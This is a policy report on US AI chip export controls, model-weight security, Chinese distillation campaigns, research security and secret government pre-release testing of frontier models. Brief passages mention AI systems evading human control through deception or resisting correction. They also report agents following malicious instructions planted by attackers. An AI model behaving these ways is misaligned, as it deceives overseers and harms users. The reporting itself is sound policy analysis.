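Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a data center in Malaysia could install Nvidia processors and sell computing time to a company in Beijing.

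The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap by regulating the supply of the chip, without redefining renting as an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes it on abroad, needs a license if they know it will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule also covers indirect supply through a middleman.

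"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H200s. The limit applies to the total across data centers that are linked to share work as one facility, so an operator cannot stay under it by spreading a customer's work across them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. If a data center buys its chips for other customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, its owner or operator needs a license at that point.

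Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one risk being cut off from future chip exports. BIS gave shipments already in transit a conditional 30-day grace period. It also commented on the legality of earlier data center arrangements with Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster considers those statements contestable.

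BIS promises case-by-case review of these licenses, while a Chinese company's own foreign facilities have faced a presumption of denial. Such a company may therefore find it easier to rent chips abroad than to own them there.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that people see online, are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. This matters to companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The exemption may be hard to enforce, because a company could use many of the same chips to train a language model, and an outside inspector could not easily tell what the chips were being used for.

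The second main change is a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The rule resembles the product standard in Salop and Scheffman's account, although the competitors it burdens are mostly not Chinese. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other consequences.

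A less prominent change affects foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-center chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now left them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer comes from a restricted country. Without these restrictions, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a foreign foundry make them.

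### Smuggling, enforcement and pending bills

The rule appeared during a dispute over whether the Commerce Department had enforced existing rules. The dispute centered on Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that sells computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

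*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The figure shows how much trade one intermediary could handle while the authorities were still working out where the chips had gone. It is not an estimate of smuggling, since only some of the chips may have reached China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused Commerce of restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed too late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Bureau of Industry and Security officials then said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release, which is an unusual way for an export-control office to describe its own rule.

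Prosecutors have pursued smugglers even as the White House relaxed the controls. On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department disclosed a case against a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. There is no reliable count of smuggled chips.

Several bills would make the controls stricter or harder for a president to relax. The House has passed one by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. It would give the policy a firmer basis than a BIS rule, which a later administration could withdraw. In mid-November senators were still considering proposals to let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China and to press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Another proposal would have Commerce track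 AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, has the same aim and would require a way to verify a chip's location. Any of these bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

### The argument over selling chips to China

The H20 and H200 decisions fit poorly with the claim that rivalry tightens security rules, because they helped both the rival's developers and an American company. Defenders of the sales deny that the United States is making a sacrifice. Huang argued for years that leaving the Chinese market would harm the country, and in April he called it "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Defenders also argue that Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's, and that the revenue will help Huawei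 improve them. Lutnick has argued that if Chinese developers build their systems on Nvidia's technology, they will depend on an American supplier.

Opponents of chip sales to China want to keep Chinese laboratories short of computing power to preserve the American lead. A chip delivered today is useful immediately, whereas Chinese dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only if it is later willing to cut off supply and Beijing has not prepared for that. BIS made part of the opponents' case when it justified the November rule by warning that models trained on the computing power the rule covers could support weapons development and cyber-espionage. Yet each approved Chinese company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s, about 130 times the quantity of rented computing that now triggers a license requirement.

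Much of the disagreement is about what a Chinese company does when it cannot get an H200. If it buys a Chinese chip instead, the control's main effect is that Nvidia loses a sale. If Chinese factories cannot make enough chips, the company trains smaller models or waits, and the control works as intended. Chinese companies' growing demand for computing suggests that a shortage is possible. But Beijing has restricted H200 imports to reduce reliance on American technology, even though its companies want the chips. This suggests that Chinese officials take the danger of dependence as seriously as Lutnick does. It also weakens his policy, since Beijing can prevent the dependence by refusing the chips.

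The reversals are compatible with the model of relative burden. The January rule fits especially well, since BIS wrote that its terms were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and it capped sales to China in proportion to American sales. But the model explains timing less well. The cost of the H20 ban to Nvidia was foreseeable from the start, so Huang's lobbying better explains why the government reversed the ban a few months later. The H200 decision followed more lobbying and a summit with Xi. Trump's remark about Lutnick also suggests that concern for the truce with China can delay a control regardless of what it costs Nvidia.

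Political pressure can work in the other direction too. Days before the November rule appeared, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. By then Nvidia had lost its most effective lobbyist. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

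The controls have become much tighter over the four years. At the start of 2022, most Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best processors without a license, either in China or through a foreign subsidiary, and could rent as many as they could afford. Both kinds of purchase now require a license, and so does supplying the chips for large-scale rental abroad. The H200 decision relaxed the controls more in practice than the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule did, because BIS had never enforced that rule, while the H200 decision opened a legal route to chips far above the threshold. That route was still open when Nvidia stopped shipping.

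## Protecting model weights and research from foreign access

Export controls on chips lose much of their value if a rival can copy the models that American companies train on those chips. A Chinese developer could steal a model's weights, train its own model on the American model's answers, or recruit someone who helped build it. American officials consider all three threats to national security, but the law treats them differently. AI companies mostly decide for themselves how well to guard their weights. Copying a model by training on its answers has mainly led to accusations, advice and threats of sanctions. Researchers who want federal money must disclose their foreign ties, and the government has punished some who did not.

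| Measure | Whom it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Export control on weights (January 2025) | Developers of the largest closed models | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |
| Pentagon security framework for AI | Defense contractors that build or host AI | Ordered by statute; binds contractors once the Pentagon changes its purchasing rules |
| Security partnerships (June 2026) | Companies that want help | Voluntary |
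| Federal advice on distillation | American AI companies | Recommendation |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Foreign developers and account resellers | Bill |
| Disclosure of foreign ties | Researchers seeking federal funds | Binding and enforced |
| Proclamation 10043 (2020) | Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain military links | Binding and enforced |

### Theft of weights

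Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back. The thief still needs chips to run the model, so chip controls limit how widely a stolen copy can be used.

How much protection a developer needs depends on who is trying to steal from it. In a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attack that a developer at that level could probably stop.

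| Level | Type of attack | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

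The RAND report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. To reach the higher security levels, a developer has to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer employees access to them and limit how much data can leave the machines that hold them. The RAND team thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

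No American law requires a company to reach any of these levels, although some state safety laws make large developers publish how they protect their weights. Several companies have voluntarily adopted similar levels. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security levels based on RAND's, with higher levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic strengthened its protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The new protections were meant to stop criminals and corporate spies, but Anthropic did not promise that they would stop a government that specifically targeted the company. Companies can also revise these commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rewrote its policy to separate the precautions it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

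Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has legally required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The Act doesn't specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop.

The United States came closest to a general rule on weights in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security included them in the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10^26 computing operations. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, from the law firm Wiley, describes a license requirement for every destination, with a presumption of denial for all but 18 partners such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Open-weight models, which anyone can download,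 were exempt, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

These would have been the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. They would mainly have restricted developers that wanted to run their own models abroad, because people who steal weights would not apply for a license. BIS never enforced the controls, but interest in restricting foreign access to models continued. Officials and lawmakers were still considering broader controls in June 2026, when the government used an export order against Anthropic, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026).

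A narrower duty could come through defense contracts. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, explicitly including model weights. The strictest requirements must give the systems that foreign spies would most want protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The Pentagon must then change its purchasing rules to require contractors to comply.

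Congress required a status report on the framework in June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework itself. It also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of each requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the Pentagon to favor speed, given Hegseth's stated priorities. They urge Congress to check that the Pentagon takes the security risks seriously.

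The Pentagon then loosened the system that Congress wanted it to build on. Under Section 1513, the framework should, as far as possible, extend existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive information. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the program's second phase, which would have required outside assessors to confirm that contractors complied. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that more than half of the 1,100-plus responses supported the pause. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the program had been "inappropriately hard" on small and medium-sized businesses. Contractors must still meet the underlying security standard, but they mostly assess themselves.

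Other federal measures depend on companies' cooperation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. The government may share intelligence with these companies, help vet employees and stage mock attacks. A Senate bill introduced in October would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but its security guidance would be voluntary (Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

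This reluctance is partly due to the burden on home developers. A weight-security rule would hurt the rival by denying it stolen models, but only home developers would have to pay for guards and vetting and accept slower work. Developers also already want to protect their most valuable property, which is a reason to leave security to them. But a theft may harm the country much more than the developer, so the developer may spend too little on stopping a foreign government.

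### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a developer's model by sending it many questions and training on its replies. The weights never leave the developer's data center, so even perfect protection against weight theft would not prevent this.

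In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek was still trying to distill OpenAI's models, Defense One (2026) reported. The same month, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or less than one percent.

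Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers, one of which controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic, which competes with these developers and supports export controls, argued that their progress depended partly on copying and therefore did not show that the controls had failed.

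The government took up the companies' complaint. On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised in a memorandum that the government would share intelligence with American developers, help them improve their defenses and explore ways to hold foreign developers accountable. The Next Web noted that the memorandum was a policy statement and imposed no sanctions. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions the same week.

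In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the broadest accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and says the Chinese government probably knew about their distillation. The agencies recommended, but did not require, that American developers look for suspicious accounts, share information with each other and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), by mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

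Congress has considered stronger measures. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign developers and account resellers behind such campaigns. It would create a public list of attackers, require officials to decide whether to add them to the Entity List, and allow the president to freeze their assets. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends leaving the asset freeze optional, because the president can bargain with a threat he is able to withdraw.

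Supporters could attach the bill to the defense authorization act for 2027. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Another House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China were still recommending that the government penalize illicit extraction.

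Existing law is poorly suited to preventing distillation. American copyright protects human authorship, so it probably does not cover a model's answers. Trade secret law is awkward to apply to answers that a company sells to millions of customers. The companies' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, but it is difficult to sue a Chinese developer that bought access through a chain of resellers. Export controls also leave a gap, because answering questions over a network generally does not count as exporting the model. American AI companies face lawsuits over their own unlicensed use of books, journalism and art as training data, which makes it harder for them to argue that training on other people's output is theft.

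Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He proposes sanctions for the fraud associated with it, such as false identities and networks of fake accounts. Prosecutors and sanctions officials would then be dealing with more familiar conduct, and ordinary distillation would not be penalized. These sanctions would not stop a developer from buying records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as harder to block.

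How much a crackdown would achieve depends on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, which is disputed. The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. Fedasiuk argues that Chinese developers do serious research of their own and that ending distillation would slow them but not stop them. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, a method of training a model by rewarding good results.

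Scale alone does not show how much distillation helped, because a developer can collect many answers that improve its model only a little. Some dates in the agencies' account are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but R1 first appeared in January 2025.

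Blacklisting may not be enough either. The Entity List restricts shipments to a company, but developers can distill a model through false accounts without receiving any shipments. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list for other reasons, yet the agencies say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Stronger sanctions would hurt American companies more. The House committees found that many of them already use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to customize. Freezing a Chinese developer's assets could disrupt payments and licensing, and Just Security warns that firms with products built on these models would face difficult questions. In September, China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. Researchers at Fudan University described the American campaign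 against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models.

American developers have also built their own defenses, some of which affect legitimate customers. In October, for example, Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Just Security reports that companies have shared less information about attacks than they might because they fear breaking antitrust law.

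### Research and researchers

Know-how is harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to the techniques that improve AI systems, and warns that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. Trade secret law is the main legal protection within companies, and prosecutors enforce it. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computing systems while working with companies in China.

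Universities publish most of their work, and since 1985 the government's policy has been to leave unclassified basic research as open as possible. Research security therefore concentrates on who pays researchers and whom they work with.

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) in January 2021, days before he left office, and the Biden administration carried it out. It requires federal agencies to make grant applicants disclose their other funding, outside jobs and any part in a foreign government's recruitment program. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run research security programs that cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, training and export controls. The disclosure rules apply to every scientific field and to ties with any country.

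Congress then wrote some of the rules into law. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 bars federal research funding for people in "malign" recruitment programs, a term that covers certain programs linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It also requires security training, which agencies introduced slowly. The Energy Department began requiring it in May 2025 and the National Science Foundation in October.

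The government has enforced disclosure through grants, lawsuits and prosecutions, in some cases under rules older than NSPM-33. Stanford University paid $1.9 million in 2023 to settle allegations that it failed to disclose foreign support for some of its researchers. The National Institutes of Health investigated 246 scientists from 2018 onward, mostly over ties to China, and 103 of them lost their jobs. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which brought criminal charges against academics, ended in February 2022 after several cases collapsed.

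Bans on particular partners are narrower. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China without special permission. The defense authorization act for 2025 stops the Pentagon from funding university research with blacklisted foreign institutions unless it grants a waiver. In 2025 the House approved a much wider ban that would have cut off federal science funding for many researchers who had recently worked with partners in China and other adversary countries. Universities objected, and Congress left the ban out of the final defense act.

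The Energy Department also restricts foreign access to its national laboratories. Since 2019, it has barred laboratory staff from joining recruitment programs run by China and other high-risk countries. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, received access to laboratory sites, information or technology in fiscal 2023. Congress then barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of nuclear weapons laboratories starting in April 2025, unless the government grants a waiver. The ban does not cover the department's many other laboratories.

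Visa policy has changed direction more often than the other rules. Trump's Proclamation 10043 of May 2020, which Biden kept, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation would affect 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started science and engineering graduate programs in the United States each year.

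In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, especially those in critical fields. By August Trump was saying that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, more than twice the number then enrolled. Neither statement changed the proclamation. That September the administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. But the fee applied to every nationality, and the administration justified it mainly as protection for American workers, so it is a poor example of a security rule.

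Critics argue that these measures drive away the people American research depends on. The think tank MacroPolo analyzed a leading 2022 conference and found that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had done their undergraduate degrees in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. If a visa refusal sends such a researcher to a Chinese laboratory, it hurts American industry and helps China.

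Studies have found fear among scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and some evidence of lost research output. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had considered leaving the country. The respondents were volunteers, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) compared American life scientists who had worked with partners in China before the National Institutes of Health investigations with others who had worked with partners elsewhere. After 2018, the output of those who had worked with partners in China fell relative to that of the others, especially when weighted by citations. Both studies mainly reflect investigations and prosecutions, and neither measures the effect of the later disclosure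 forms and training.

Defenders of stricter rules answer that sensitive collaboration continues. In September 2025, Republicans on the House committee on China counted more than 1,400 papers from a two-year period that combined Pentagon funding with Chinese partners, many of them linked to China's defense sector. The count doesn't show what China learned from the papers, and anyone could read the published results. Still, disclosure appears not to have stopped the collaborations that worry defense officials most.

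The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2024–25, but the pandemic and better universities in China also contributed. Established AI researchers have been more likely to stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. Those researchers had already built careers in the United States, so their decisions may be weak evidence of what students who are still choosing where to study will do.

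## Government testing of models before release

A model can be dangerous even if nobody steals its weights, because criminals and careless users can pay for access. A government has to test the model before its release, or see the developer's own test results, to learn about such dangers in time. An executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required the Commerce Department to make American developers report those results. Pre-release testing regained the president's backing in June 2026, but as a voluntary test of hacking ability led by security agencies.

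### Biden's reporting requirement

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, archived in AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples of such threats were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

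Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any developer was known to have used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

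The order left testing voluntary. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance, companies had to report only the red-team tests they had chosen to run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. They did not have to give the government access to the model or wait for its approval, so a company could have released a model right after reporting an alarming result.

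Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Because the duty rested on a security law and was run by a security office, it served security as well as safety from the start.

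Trump had campaigned against Biden's order as a danger to innovation, and he revoked it on his first day back in office. This modestly loosened safety rules. It also withdrew a security measure, Biden's instruction that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models capable of aiding cyberattacks. A government that cared only about relative burden would have kept that measure, so Trump's wish to undo his predecessor's policy better explains why he revoked the whole order.

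### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Voluntary testing continued after the revocation. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before release. Britain had a similar institute that also depended on companies' cooperation. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

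In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. In June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

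The tests changed less than the new names suggest. The joint tests of 2024 already focused on biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the models' safeguards, and did not examine discrimination. Britain's institute also kept working on loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' wishes and resist correction. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended.

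The American institute, now called CAISI, changed more. In March 2025 Wired reported that the institute had told research partners to drop "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their goals and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". CAISI also began assessing foreign models. That September it reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Companies can use that information when choosing a model. Publishing it may also drive customers away from DeepSeek without burdening American developers, so a government that wants to burden its rival has a reason to do this kind of testing.

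More American companies later agreed to have their models tested. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a NIST notice of May 5, 2026 announcing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed to CAISI's program as proof that the government could get what it needed without coercion.

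### From the May draft to the June order

By then, models had appeared that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The legal publisher Mondaq names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the reason the administration changed course. A draft executive order in May would have given the government access to such models for up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing. According to Leodex's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review*, he worried that parts of it could slow American developers and weaken the country's position against China. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which set the limit at 30 days. Some trade publications wrongly reported that he signed the order on May 21.

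The president gave competition with China as his reason, which is unusually direct evidence that rivalry weakened a rule. But developers also benefit from a shorter wait, and he might have given the same reason in public if he had only been doing what they wanted.

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, set up the review and gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design it with AI developers. The agencies were required only to consult Commerce and NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

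Under the first clause, the NSA's director consults other officials and then sets the classified threshold of hacking ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not know how close its next model is to the threshold.

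Under the second clause, developers may ask whether a model under development is covered, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one. The government must protect the model's confidentiality and the developer's intellectual property. The clause does not specify what happens if the agencies find the model dangerous.

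Developers and the government then choose the trusted partners together, so that defenders, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, can find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. A purely domestic safety test would not need this head start. The delay is useful only if the partners finish their repairs before the release. Another part of the order calls for giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to covered models where appropriate. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find and repair software flaws.

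The last clause states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The clause applies only to Section 3, so it does not stop officials from using their powers under other laws. Ten days later, Commerce used export controls against two Anthropic models.

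### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the framework on time, but a White House official who confirmed this on August 3 refused to describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. They asked for freedom to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on different users, and the White House agreed, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

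Staff from Meta and Nvidia joined the three companies at a White House meeting on August 4. Smaller companies and developers of open-source models were mostly absent from these talks (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The White House planned to give details of its AI framework only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was unclear whether any allied government would count as a trusted partner.

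There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a detailed hacking benchmark could help attackers improve their own systems. Critics mostly want the other parts of the framework made public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmark classified but publishing a rough threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. In September, 28 organizations, including the left-leaning Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that he might need to withhold some parts and warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies.

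The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for documents about the government's AI testing framework and set out its case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, with almost everything blacked out except the names of some officials (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records that answered a narrower request, although it had reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The framework was still secret in early November.

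The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31, according to the list of withheld records summarized in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified national-security information. In August, however, the White House official told Axios that officials would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified, which suggested the text was not classified then.

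Twenty-eight of the records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated June 25, five weeks before the government finished the framework that sets the rules for choosing those partners.

### Is it a license?

OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 model on June 26, the day after the first of those messages. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks before the preview worked as a threat to every other developer. Officials can also persuade developers less openly, for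 example through government contracts and research funding.

A company that needs a license breaks the law if it releases a model without one. OpenAI would not have broken any published rule by launching on June 26, but it had reason to fear the consequences. This informal pressure may be harder to challenge, because a company can appeal the refusal of a license but has no decision to take to court if it agreed to a request. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what appeal developers would have.

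OpenAI's delay came before the framework was complete, so it is evidence of how officials acted without finished rules. The framework may since have limited officials' discretion or only put it in writing, and outsiders cannot tell which without reading the text. For now, the review is best described as legally voluntary, though companies face considerable pressure to take part.

Many of the critics want more testing. Protect Democracy says frontier models should undergo rigorous safety and security tests. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to disclosure and court review. These critics mainly object that the president decides in secret and without clear authority from Congress.

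### What the test leaves out

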